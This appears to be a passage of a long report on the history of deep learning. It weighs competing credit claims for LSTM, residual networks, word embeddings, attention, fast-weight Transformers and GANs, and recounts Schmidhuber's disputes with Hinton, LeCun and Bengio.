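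Bengio's group also helped make pre-training unnecessary. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio worked out how large the random starting weights should be, given the size of each layer, to keep signals at roughly the same strength as they pass through the network. The switch to rectified units removed another cause of shrinking signals. In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet competition without pre-training.

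Training layer by layer has since almost disappeared. Pre-training in the wider sense is more important than ever, because developers first train language models to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. That task is closer to the one Schmidhuber gave his lowest network than to anything in the 2006 paper. But developers train all the layers at once, and predicting the next word was an old idea in language research, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

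### LSTM

Hochreiter's other answer in 1991 was to make the factor exactly 1. He took a unit that passes on its total input unchanged, so that its slope is 1, and connected it to itself with a fixed weight of 1. In its simplest form the memory cell of an LSTM network works in the same way:

c_t = c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

At step t, the cell multiplies new information, g_t, by an input gate, i_t, and adds the result to its previous content to get its new content, c_t. The gate is a unit with a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input and the network's recent output. If the cell contains 0.7 and the gate stays at 0 for 100 steps, the cell still contains 0.7. Changing the old content by a small amount changes the new content by the same amount, so the error signal travelling back along the cell is multiplied by 1 at each step and is unchanged after 100 steps.

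This also avoids the trade-off that Bengio and his co-authors proved. The cell has no stable state to return to, so noise would normally alter what it stores, but a closed input gate keeps the noise out. An output gate controls when the stored value can affect the rest of the network.

Hochreiter's thesis already contained most of this. He described a linear unit with a self-connection of 1.0, along with one unit to multiply its input and another to multiply its output, and called the combination a memory module. He tested a version without the output gate on delays of 100 steps, and it succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with predictable sequences and 29 of 30 with unpredictable ones. In the thesis, he credits Schmidhuber by name with the idea of the stack but does not credit him with the memory unit. On this evidence, Hochreiter was the main inventor of LSTM, and his name comes first on the 1997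 paper. Schmidhuber supervised the thesis, co-wrote the paper and led much of the later development.

Hochreiter compared the methods on a task in which the network has to repeat the first symbol of a sequence at the end.

| Method | Delay in steps | Successful trials | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 22–78% | 254,000–1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | No success after 5 million |
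| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | No success after 5 million |
| Schmidhuber's stack | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

The first two methods in the table compute ordinary gradients in different ways. LSTM's inventors chose the task, which is artificial and suits LSTM, but the contrast is too large for careful tuning to explain.

The original cell had trouble with continuous streams of data, because it kept adding and never cleared itself. In 1999 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, f_t:

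c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

The error signal is now multiplied by f_t at each step. If f_t is 0.99, about 37 per cent of the signal survives 100 steps, and at 0.9 it vanishes as before. Unlike in an ordinary network, training can set the gate close to 1 when something is worth remembering and close to 0 when it is not. Nearly all later LSTM networks have this gate. In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho, Bengio and colleagues introduced a simpler, related design, the gated recurrent unit, in which one gate controls both how much to keep and how much to replace.

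LSTM became a commercial success in the 2010s. In 2013 Alex Graves, who had studied under Schmidhuber and moved to Hinton's group, used it with Mohamed and Hinton to set a record on a standard test of recognising speech sounds. Google used LSTM for voice search by 2015. In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google showed that one LSTM network could process a sentence and another could produce its translation. Google Translate switched to a much larger LSTM system in 2016, which made about 60 per cent fewer errors on simple sentences, on average, than the old system. In 2017 Facebook was using LSTM for about 4.5 billion translations a day. By the time of the award, the employers of both Hinton and LeCun had relied on LSTM for years, though the transformer, a design based on attention, was starting to replace it in language work.

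### Highway Networks and ResNet

By 2015 better starting weights had made networks of 20 or 30 layers practical, but much deeper ones still failed. In May Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, transferred the gates of LSTM from steps in time to layers. In an ordinary layer, the output is some function H of the input x. In a highway layer it is:

y = T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x

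The gate T lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input. When T is near 0 the layer simply copies its input, and the error signal passes back almost unchanged. Training starts with the gates nearly closed, so even a very deep network begins by copying. (The same formula, applied to time steps instead of layers, describes the gated recurrent unit.)

In *Training Very Deep Networks*, the full version of the work, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) trained ordinary and highway networks of 10 to 100 layers on handwritten digits, trying 100 settings for each kind. Ordinary networks got much worse beyond 20 layers. At 100 layers, the highway network's training error was more than 100 times lower than the ordinary network's, and highway networks of over 1,000 layers did not stall in early trials. But the extra depth had not yet improved recognition. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs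 in ten classes, a 19-layer highway network was right 92.5 per cent of the time and a 32-layer one 91.2 per cent, though the deeper one had only about half as many weights.

In December a team at Microsoft published ResNet, the residual network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, left out the gates:

y = F(x) + x

A block of two or three layers computes F, and the network adds the block's input to the result. The block therefore only has to learn the residual, the difference between its input and the desired output. If the input is 1.00 and the ideal output is 1.02, F has to be 0.02. If the output should equal the input, F has to be zero, which is easy to achieve with small weights.

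In the team's experiment on ImageNet, an ordinary network's error rate for single guesses rose from 27.9 to 28.5 per cent when it grew from 18 to 34 layers. With the added connections, which required no extra weights, the error rate fell from 27.9 to 25.0 per cent. The team then trained a network of 152 layers and won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a combination of several networks that had a five-guess error rate of 3.57 per cent. The team's paper is among the most cited in any science.

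With ResNet, great depth improved results on a hard task, which the highway experiments had not achieved. The 2025 survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* overstates ResNet's depth as "far beyond what was previously feasible", since the 100-layer highway networks came first. Kaiming He and colleagues cited both highway papers and called the highway work "concurrent", although the first paper had been public for seven months.

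### Are the gates useful?

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) pointed out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that a ResNet block is a highway layer with both gates fixed at 1. This is true only if the layer has separate gates for H(x) and x. The highway papers include this general form, but their experiments used a simplified version in which opening one gate closes the other, so they can't both be 1.

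The difference matters at great depth. If a highway gate copies 0.9 of the input at each of 100 layers, the copied part again shrinks to less than 0.003 per cent. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, showed that a path with no gates leaves a constant 1 in the gradient:

∂E/∂x_early = ∂E/∂x_late × (1 + the effect through the blocks in between)

The signal therefore reaches the early layers even if the weights in the blocks are tiny. This is very close to Hochreiter's reasoning of 1991. It also fits poorly with the first ResNet paper, which had argued that other techniques already kept the gradients at a healthy size, so vanishing gradients were probably not why ordinary deep networks failed.

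Both teams then tested the designs against each other. Lower numbers are better throughout the table. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

| Test | Run by | No gates (ResNet) | Gates (highway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | He and colleagues | 6.61% error | 8.70% error at best |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | Greff and colleagues | 7.17% error | 7.29–7.53% error |
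| Predicting words | Greff and colleagues | Perplexity 91.3 | Perplexity 79.1 |

Greff and colleagues attributed the poor result for gates on CIFAR-10 to the Microsoft team's choice of weak gates, which looked at only one position in the image at a time. Their own gates were as powerful as the layers they controlled, and nearly closed the gap. But they used 50 layers instead of 110, so they did not rule out harm from gates at 110 layers. For images, gates added complexity without any benefit. They helped in the language test, but it used only a few such layers and so had little to do with depth.

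### Did residual learning begin in Munich?

In a 2025 note, *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber argued that deep residual learning began with Hochreiter's thesis. In his account, the self-connection with a weight of 1.0 was the first residual connection, LSTM built on it, highway networks extended it to ordinary deep networks, and ResNet is a highway network with open gates.

The thesis does contain the essential trick, and uses it for the same purpose. A recurrent network unrolled over 100 steps is a deep network whose layers share their weights. At every layer, Hochreiter's memory unit adds something new to an exact copy of its old value. Others besides Schmidhuber have connected the two kinds of network. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016), by Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio, who belonged to neither camp, linked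 ResNets with recurrent networks and described highway networks as inspired by LSTM.

The claim that all of residual learning "began" with Hochreiter's 1991 thesis is harder to defend. Connections that skip layers are older than the thesis, although their weights were learned. Hochreiter fixed the weight at 1, but he used the connection in a few memory units, to carry information through time. He did not suggest putting one around every block of a network that processes single images, and nobody seems to have done so successfully at great depth until 2015. Schmidhuber's own group, which knew LSTM better than anyone, also took until 2015 to publish this step, which suggests that it was not obvious.

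Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber named LSTM as the inspiration for highway networks. The Microsoft team cited both LSTM and highway networks but explained its idea by referring to image retrieval and numerical methods for solving equations, so influence on ResNet is harder to trace. Hochreiter has priority for the constant path, Srivastava and his co-authors have it for very deep networks with such paths between layers, and the Microsoft team found the simple form that almost everyone now uses. Transformers, including those behind today's language models, add the input of each block to its output as ResNet does.

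### What ACM left out

ACM's list of accomplishments leaves out LSTM and its authors, partly because it covers only work by the three winners and their collaborators. But it also leaves out Bengio's 1994 theorem and Hinton's deep belief networks, so it credits nobody with explaining the vanishing gradient or reviving deep networks in 2006. The only entry from this part of the history is the Boltzmann machine, which has less to do with how people train deep networks today than LSTM or ResNet do.

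## Who introduced word embeddings, attention and generative adversarial networks?

Bengio's group published the most influential versions of all three techniques, but other researchers had worked on similar ideas earlier. In 1986 Hinton had a network learn a short list of numbers for each person in a family tree, which amounts to an embedding. Alex Graves used a kind of attention to generate handwriting in 2013. Schmidhuber described pairs of competing networks in 1990, and in 1991 he described a network that does part of the arithmetic of today's Transformers. Bengio's group acknowledged Hinton's influence, but there is no good evidence that it drew on Schmidhuber's networks for attention or GANs.

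### Predicting the next word

The first contribution ACM listed for Bengio was combining neural networks with probabilistic models of sequences in the 1990s. Such a model gives every possible sequence a probability, so a program can choose the most likely reading of a whole utterance or, as in the cheque reader, a whole amount. In 2000 Bengio and his brother Samy used a network to model a long list of variables by predicting each one from those before it. Bengio's language model applied the same idea to words.

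Counting word sequences is a poor way to predict the next word, because almost every long sequence is new. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 possible sequences of ten words. The standard programs of the time, n-gram models, usually counted which words had followed the last two words in the training text. Most of them also treated every word as unrelated to every other, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" did not raise the probability they gave to "A dog was running in a room".

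In a 2000 conference paper, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent proposed giving each word a list of numbers, which the network would learn while learning to predict the next word. They and Christian Jauvin described the method fully in a 2003 journal article with the same title.

1. It looked up the four preceding words in a table that held 30 numbers for each word.
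2. It joined the four lists into one list of 120 numbers and passed this to 100 hidden units.
3. It computed a score for each of the 16,383 words in its vocabulary and converted the scores into probabilities.
4. During training, backpropagation changed the weights to make the actual next word more probable, and changed the 120 numbers from the table in the same way.

The last step produces the embeddings. "Cat" and "dog" tend to occur before and after the same words, so training adjusts their numbers in similar ways. Small changes in the numbers cause only small changes in the prediction, so training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of similar sentences about a dog.

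Bengio and colleagues measured their network's performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied English, the network scored 252, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 252 words. The best n-gram model scored 312. On Associated Press news, with 14 million words of training text, the network scored 109 and the best n-gram model 117. The news network had about 12 million adjustable parameters, and training it for five passes through the text took three weeks on 40 processors.

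Some of the gain came from averaging the network's predictions with those of a simple n-gram model. Without averaging, the networks with hidden units scored between 268 and 293 on the Brown corpus, still better than 312. The network also improved when it was given four preceding words instead of two, while the n-gram models did not.

### An old idea, by Bengio's own account

Bengio and colleagues called the use of learned lists of numbers to represent symbols an "(old) idea" from the early days of neural network research, and they cited a 1986 paper by Hinton and a 1990 paper by Jeffrey Elman.

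Hinton had come close to word embeddings with his family-tree network. Its later layers received information about Colin only through the six weights leading out of his input unit. Those six weights are an embedding, and counterparts in the two families ended up with similar embeddings, just as "cat" and "dog" do in a language model.

Hinton's network learned 100 facts about 24 people, while Bengio's 2003 network learned to predict ordinary text with a vocabulary of about 17,000 words. Bengio's network also used the same table for every position in the sentence, so whatever it learned about "dog" as the last word also applied when "dog" came three words earlier. Bengio and colleagues cited a precedent for sharing the table this way, a 1996 network by Søren Riis and Anders Krogh for predicting the structure of proteins.

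Schmidhuber has a claim to the other half of the idea, predicting text with a neural network. In *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, he and Heil trained a network to estimate the probability of the next character from the preceding ones and used the estimates to compress files. A compressor can give likely characters short codes and unlikely ones long codes. Ideally, a character with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/256 takes eight. The method compressed short German newspaper articles better than the Lempel-Ziv algorithms used in common compression programs.

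The better a model predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to compress it. Lowering the perplexity from 312 to 252, for example, would save about 0.3 bits per word. Schmidhuber and Heil's neural text compressor from the mid-1990s was therefore a language model, but it worked on characters. An alphabet is small and its letters carry little meaning, so there was much less reason to learn which symbols were alike.

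Their work influenced Mahoney (2000), who built a faster neural compressor and wrote that he was following their approach. Bengio and colleagues knew of Schmidhuber's 1996 journal version by 2003, because they cited it as "related", but the citation doesn't show that it shaped their design. Their debt to Hinton is much clearer, because they described their model as a large-scale application of the old idea.

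ACM's claim that Bengio "introduced" word embeddings is too strong if it refers to the basic idea. He and his co-authors were the first to show that learned word vectors could improve a statistical model of ordinary text on a realistic scale. ACM named none of the co-authors, although Ducharme and Vincent had worked on the model since its first version.

### Attention in translation

In the neural translation systems of early 2014, one recurrent network read a sentence and passed only a list of numbers to a second network, which wrote the translation. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Kyunghyun Cho, a researcher in Bengio's group who had built one of these systems, showed with colleagues that its translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer.

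Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list of numbers, h_j, for each source word j. Before writing word i of the translation, their program scores every source word for relevance. A small network does the scoring by comparing h_j with the current state of the writing network. The program then converts the scores into weights and takes a weighted average:

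weight_ij = e^(score_ij) / Σ_k e^(score_ik)

context_i = Σ_j weight_ij × h_j

A function called softmax converts the source words' scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The writing network uses the weighted average to choose its next word, and the program then computes new weights for the following word. Because every step is smooth, backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest, and nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English one.

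Spreading the weight over several words helps when the translation of one word depends on another. In French, "the" can become *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the noun. A program that links each word to exactly one other would have to translate the "the" in "the man" without using "man". Bahdanau's system gave weight to both words and correctly produced *l'homme*.

The researchers compared how well systems translated 3,003 sentences from English into French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with one by a human. Higher scores are better.

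| System | All sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, without attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Neural, with attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Neural, with attention and longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses, a conventional system | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added almost nine points, a very large gain. The neural system still scored lower than Moses overall, mainly because its vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. The gain was greatest on long sentences, as the researchers had expected. In one of these, the system with attention correctly translated "based on his status as a health care worker", which the system without attention had translated as "based on his state of health".

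Bahdanau, then at Jacobs University in Bremen, was the first author of the attention paper, and Bengio was the last. Cho had developed the kind of network the paper extended and had identified the weakness that attention fixed. ACM credited attention to Bengio's "group" without naming Bahdanau or Cho.

The closest forerunner was a handwriting generator that Graves published in 2013. To draw the letters of a given text, his network also learned where to place weights on its input. The weights could move only forwards, which suits handwriting but not translation, because languages order their words differently. Bahdanau and colleagues allowed the weights to go anywhere in the sentence. They explained this difference and described Graves's system as similar to theirs, but did not say whether they had started from it, so influence is plausible but unproven.

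### The Transformer and the networks of 1991

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, published the Transformer, which uses attention without a recurrent network. Each word in a text attends to other words in the same text. Removing recurrence makes training much faster, because the program can process all the words at once instead of one at a time.

From the numbers for each word, a Transformer computes three lists called a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the word is looking for, the key determines how well the word matches other words' queries, and the value is what it passes on. The output for word i is then:

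y_i = Σ_j weight_ij × v_j

The weights come from applying softmax to the scores k_j · q_i. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. In a language model, the weighted sum covers only word i and the words before it.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, connected this to work that Schmidhuber first published in 1991. His 1992 article *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* describes a network that learns to change the weights of a second network while the second is in use. Weights normally stay fixed after training, but the second network's "fast" weights change with every input and so act as a short-term memory. Schmidhuber offered the design as an alternative to recurrent networks and tested it in two experiments with unknown time delays.

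One way of changing the fast weights is to add an outer product, a table containing every number in one list multiplied by every number in another. In today's terms, the first network produces a value v_i and a key k_i at each step and updates the weights W:

W_i = W_(i−1) + v_i ⊗ k_i

Suppose the first key is (1, 0) with value (5, 2), and the second key is (0, 1) with value (1, 4). Adding the two outer products gives a table with rows (5, 1) and (2, 4). Multiplying this table by the query (1, 0) gives (5, 2), the first value. The query (0.5, 0.5) matches both keys equally and gives (3, 3), the average of the two values.

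Attention without softmax gives the same answers. If the weights are simply the scores, the output is:

y_i = Σ_j v_j (k_j · q_i) = (Σ_j v_j ⊗ k_j) q_i = W_i q_i

The program can therefore add up the outer products as it goes and apply the query at the end, instead of comparing the query with every earlier key. The derivation is short and correct, but Schmidhuber was not the first to notice a connection. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that Jimmy Ba and his co-authors, including Hinton, had pointed out a relation between fast weights and attention in 2016.

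Parts of the 1991 network also had precedents. Christoph von der Malsburg wrote about rapidly changing connections in 1981, and Hinton and David Plaut studied a network with fast and slow weights in 1987. Researchers had used fixed rules to store associations as sums of outer products since the 1960s. According to Schlag and colleagues, Schmidhuber added a network that learns by gradient descent what to write into the fast weights of another network.

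### What the equivalence leaves out

The title of the 2021 paper refers to *linear* Transformers, which omit the usual softmax and need less computation. An ordinary Transformer keeps the softmax, and the exponential in it does not split into one factor for the key and another for the query. The program therefore cannot merge all the past keys and values into a table of fixed size and has to store every one of them. Its memory grows with the text, while the memory of the 1991 network stays the same size and eventually fills up.

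Schlag and colleagues measured this limit. They gave networks a list of key-value pairs and then asked for the value for one of the keys. With keys of 64 numbers, linear attention began to make mistakes at about 60 pairs, while ordinary attention had trouble only beyond 500.

The difference also appears on real text. In their smaller test on Wikipedia articles, an ordinary Transformer had a perplexity of 34.1 and a linear one 38.3. The researchers reduced the linear Transformer's perplexity to 35.5 by letting it correct an old association instead of only adding a new one. Their linear networks also ran almost twice as fast as the ordinary Transformer, partly because of specially written code. The older design therefore has advantages, but the part it lacks is important for accuracy.

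Another, smaller difference is that the 1991 network applied its fast weights directly to the input, whereas a Transformer first computes a separate query. The query for a word can therefore match words quite unlike it.

Schmidhuber has priority for the central calculation in linear Transformers, which other researchers developed in 2020 to make Transformers more efficient. His priority does not extend to softmax attention over a stored list of words, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced to translation and which ordinary Transformers use.

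Bahdanau and colleagues cited Hochreiter's thesis and the LSTM paper, so they knew of work from Munich, but they cited none of the papers on fast weights. Schlag and colleagues describe the Transformer's mechanism as an extension of Bahdanau's. Their equations show that fast weights and linear Transformers are related, but this isn't evidence that anyone derived one from the other. Fast weights have had a clearer influence since 2021, because the comparison gave researchers ideas for improving linear Transformers.

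### How adversarial networks work

Researchers call the two networks in a GAN the generator, G, and the discriminator, D. The generator makes its images from random numbers, z, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two networks to counterfeiters and the police. Both train on the same objective, which D tries to make as large as possible and G as small as possible:

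V = average of log D(x) over real data + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs

If the discriminator gives every real image a probability of 0.9 and every artificial one 0.1, V is about −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives every image 0.5, V falls to about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V the generator can achieve against an ideal discriminator, and that it does so only when its images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. They conceded in the published version that the proofs do not apply to actual networks, which cannot represent every possible function.

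Backpropagation through the discriminator works out how each pixel of an artificial image should change to make the discriminator more likely to accept it, and then how the generator's weights should change to produce those pixels. Early in training, the generator learns little this way because its images are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The researchers therefore had the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. When D is 0.01, this function is about 100 times steeper than the original objective, which gives the generator a much larger gradient.

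The GAN's first results were promising but not consistently better than those of rival methods. On handwritten digits, it scored 225 on a rough measure of how well its samples matched the test data, compared with 214 for the best rival. On faces, it scored 2,057, compared with 2,110 for a rival. Training could fail if the generator learned to turn many random inputs into the same image, which the researchers called "the Helvetica scenario".

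Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, illustrated the appeal of adversarial training with an experiment by other researchers on predicting the next frame of a video of a turning head. The head could end up in several slightly different positions. A network trained to minimise average error blended these positions, which blurred the face and made the ears almost vanish. Adversarial training produced a sharp frame because a discriminator can easily detect blur.

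### Curiosity and predictability

Schmidhuber had published two methods in which one network is trained to increase another's errors. In artificial curiosity, from 1990, a controller chooses actions and a second network, the world model, predicts what happens next. The model learns to reduce its errors, while the controller's reward is the size of those errors. The controller therefore seeks out situations that the model cannot yet predict, and moves on once the model has learned them. In an unpredictable environment it can get stuck, for example in front of a television showing random noise. To fix this, Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that the controller be rewarded for the model's improvement instead of its errors.

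Predictability minimisation, from 1991–92, is a method for encoding data efficiently. An encoder turns each image into a code of several numbers. A predictor is trained to guess each number from the others, while the encoder is trained to make those guesses fail. If there are eight equally common images, the ideal code has three binary digits. Each digit is 1 for half the images, and knowing two of them does not help to guess the third.

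| Method | What the first network produces | What the second network predicts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curiosity | Actions | The results of the actions | Exploring an environment |
| Predictability minimisation | A code for each image | Each part of the code from the other parts | Finding independent features |
| GAN | Artificial data | Whether the data are real | Producing realistic data |

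Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, argued that a GAN is artificial curiosity in a very simple environment. The environment contains a set of real images. The controller receives no input, and its only action is to produce an image, which a real image replaces in a fixed share of trials. The environment then returns 1 if the image belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. The world model, which predicts this output, is the discriminator, and the controller, which is rewarded for the world model's errors, is the generator.

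This reasoning is mathematically sound, but a GAN is useful mostly because of the choice of environment. A curious controller normally has nothing to imitate and moves away from whatever has become familiar. Surprising the model amounts to imitating real images only if the environment does nothing but indicate whether an image belongs to a given set. Schmidhuber does not say that he described such an environment in 1990. His case is therefore weaker than the one for Linnainmaa, whose method computes the gradients of a neural network without modification.

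Schmidhuber also pointed to a 2010 web post by Olli Niemitalo, which he regards as the first description of what researchers now call a conditional GAN. Niemitalo's generator filled in missing parts of data and used varied inputs instead of random numbers. Schmidhuber describes this as much closer to a GAN than either of his own methods.

### The argument from 2014 to 2020

The June 2014 version of *Generative Adversarial Nets* did not mention predictability minimisation (PM) in its discussion of related work. When the researchers submitted the paper to NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, one of three anonymous reviewers observed that the new system seemed to reverse the direction of the older one, and asked whether it should "perhaps be called 'inverse PM'".

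Goodfellow and his co-authors replied that the competition in predictability minimisation was "more qualitative than formal", since each network had its own objective. They added that nearly all engineering involves competition between two forces of some kind. They also complained that it was hard to write a paper in this area without other researchers asking for citations.

In the version published that December, Goodfellow and colleagues called predictability minimisation the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and listed three differences:

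- Competition is the only thing that trains a GAN, whereas in the older method it merely supplements some other task.
- A GAN's generator produces a whole image for the other network to examine, whereas the older method compares single numbers.
- A GAN is a game in which one side maximises what the other minimises, whereas the older method has an ordinary objective to minimise.

Goodfellow gave a tutorial on GANs at the same conference in Barcelona on 4 December 2016, according to his slides, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2016). During the talk, Schmidhuber stood up in the audience and asked how GANs differed from predictability minimisation. Goodfellow answered that the GAN paper already compared the two, and that he wanted to use the session to teach people about GANs. The exchange became well known among researchers but did not resolve the dispute.

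Schmidhuber then made his case in the 2019 paper, which *Neural Networks* published in July 2020. He rejected the first and third differences. He wrote that in several of his group's papers, competition was the only training criterion and there was no "other task". He also quoted papers from 1996 and 1999 in which the encoder maximises the function that the predictor minimises, or "essentially the same" function in the 1996 wording. On this evidence he is right, and the published GAN paper describes his method inaccurately.

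The second difference still holds. Schmidhuber acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no paper on predictability minimisation had explicitly mentioned using it to generate data. The method could have generated data with a decoder, a network that turns codes back into images, but his group left the decoder out of several later papers because it wanted the codes for other purposes.

None of this shows that Goodfellow got the idea from Schmidhuber. A more likely source is noise-contrastive estimation, a 2010 method by Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen that trains a model by having it distinguish real data from a fixed kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues discussed this method in June 2014, before the reviews, and explained that learning slows down once the noise is too easy to recognise. A generator that keeps improving solves that problem. The 2014 reviewers did not mention artificial curiosity,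 now Schmidhuber's main argument, which suggests that the resemblance was not obvious even to a reviewer looking for forerunners.

Schmidhuber trained two neural networks against each other by gradient descent before Goodfellow did. Goodfellow and his co-authors were the first to produce realistic images with such a pair, and later research on GANs started from their paper.

### Goodfellow's part

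Goodfellow was a student at the Université de Montréal when he thought of GANs. In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), he dated the idea to about two weeks before the conference deadline. He was recalling this 11 years later, but the date fits the paper, which one reviewer called "quite preliminary".

The GAN paper has eight authors, with Goodfellow first and Bengio last. Of the other six, Jean Pouget-Abadie and Sherjil Ozair were visiting from universities in France and India, and Mehdi Mirza, Bing Xu, David Warde-Farley and Aaron Courville were in Montreal. Goodfellow is the only co-worker ACM named in its three entries for Bengio, but ACM wrote that Bengio developed GANs with Goodfellow, which reverses the order of their names on the paper.

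## What did Schmidhuber object to, and how did the laureates reply?

Jürgen Schmidhuber objects that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio received credit for methods that other people had published first, and that they kept leaving those people out even after learning of the earlier work. He made the case at length in June 2015, almost four years before ACM announced the award, and was still extending it in 2026. LeCun answered that the earlier researchers had ideas but had not made them work in machine learning. Hinton agreed that he had not invented backpropagation and said he had never claimed to. ACM does not seem to have published a formal response, nor Bengio a general one.

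### Schmidhuber's career

Schmidhuber's doctoral dissertation, *Dynamische neuronale Netze und das fundamentale raumzeitliche Lernproblem* (1990), was about credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps in a long process led to a later success or failure. Backpropagation is one solution, since it calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Schmidhuber later also applied the term to scientists. His 2015 critique and his history of the field, *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), both begin by calling machine learning "the science of credit assignment".

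Schmidhuber later directed IDSIA, the Swiss institute whose networks won image-recognition contests in 2011 and 2012, and then took a second post at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. He therefore has his own claim to credit in this dispute, and he has also done the most work to document its history.

### The critique of the *Nature* review

In May 2015 the three future laureates published a nine-page review called "Deep learning" in *Nature*. Schmidhuber replied the next month with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. According to Schmidhuber, the three called themselves the "Deep Learning Conspiracy". He accused them of citing each other heavily while failing to credit the pioneers of the field, and listed nine objections.

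Some of Schmidhuber's objections were on behalf of other people. The review did not mention Ivakhnenko, who had trained deep networks in the 1960s, or Linnainmaa. It credited the revival of deep networks around 2006 to researchers whom CIFAR had brought together, which in practice meant the authors' own laboratories. Schmidhuber pointed out that other people had been using Ivakhnenko's kind of network for decades, and that Sven Behnke had trained a deep network to repair damaged images by 2003. The term "deep learning" was also older than the revival, since Rina Dechter introduced it to machine learning in 1986 and Igor Aizenberg and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2000.

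Six of the nine objections were at least partly about work by Schmidhuber's own group. The review described successes in speech recognition from 2009 and 2012, but LSTM networks had already beaten traditional speech recognisers on some tasks in 2007. It presented networks with a separate memory as a recent proposal, although Schmidhuber had described similar designs in the early 1990s. It also described networks that learn where to look in an image as a future development, although he and Rudolf Huber had published work on such networks in 1991.

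A nine-page review has to leave out most of a field's history, so a single omission proves little. Schmidhuber's stronger objection is to the pattern of citations. In a passage on how unsupervised learning had revived interest in deep networks, the review cited eight papers, which he described as almost exclusively the authors' own work from after 2005. The review did cite the 1997 LSTM paper he co-wrote and, as he acknowledged, Werbos's thesis.

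Other objections were weaker. According to the review, most specialists in computer vision had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. Schmidhuber called this misleading because such networks had won contests from 2009 onwards. But despite these wins, most of those specialists did keep their own methods until AlexNet. Schmidhuber also traced pattern recognition back to Gauss and Legendre, who fitted formulas to data in the early 1800s, but he called this a "little quibble".

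He ended by saying that Google had hired Hinton and Facebook had hired LeCun, so the three might have "the best PR machines of the Western world" behind them. He predicted that the published record would count for more in the long run.

### LeCun's answer

LeCun replied online but declined to go through the nine points because he considered it pointless. According to *深度学习大神也撕逼*, a Chinese summary on the programmers' site CSDN, he said that many people had used the chain rule or convolution without seeing how to apply them to machine learning, which he did not consider inventing backpropagation. He said a very few others had thought of training multilayer systems with signals sent backwards, but had not got it to work. LeCun added that his own 1987 thesis had connected backpropagation with the adjoint method, which control engineers used.

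He also defended the remark about convolutional networks by mentioning the many papers on them that reviewers had rejected. This is fair evidence that the subject was unfashionable, although he had written some of those papers himself.

LeCun's standard gives the credit to whoever makes an idea work. This is closer to ACM's criterion, a "trendsetting" achievement, than Schmidhuber's standard is, but it does not always favour the laureates. LSTM was working in commercial products by 2015, and IDSIA had won four contests with deep convolutional networks before AlexNet won ImageNet. In raising the adjoint method, LeCun also concedes that control engineers had a version of backpropagation first. Someone who makes another person's idea work still has to cite that person.

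LeCun was blunter the next year, in an email for John Markoff's 2016 New York Times profile of Schmidhuber. He called Schmidhuber "manically obsessed with recognition" and wrote that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he did not deserve. Schmidhuber complained that LeCun had not given any examples. The complaint was fair, because the accusation cannot be checked without them.

### The Honda Prize and Hinton's reply

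Japan's Honda Foundation gave Hinton its 2019 prize. In April 2020, Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique that identified "six false and/or misleading attributions of credit" in the foundation's press release, as Synced reported. These concerned backpropagation, pre-training, speech recognition, image recognition, dropout and Hinton's overall importance to AI.

Schmidhuber accepted that Hinton had "made significant contributions" to the field, but objected that Honda credited him with other people's inventions, which Hinton had not cited. He suggested that missing citations in Hinton's best-known papers might explain some of Honda's mistakes. If so, Hinton would be partly responsible for statements he did not write. The suggestion is plausible, because a press office is more likely to read a famous paper than to look for earlier work.

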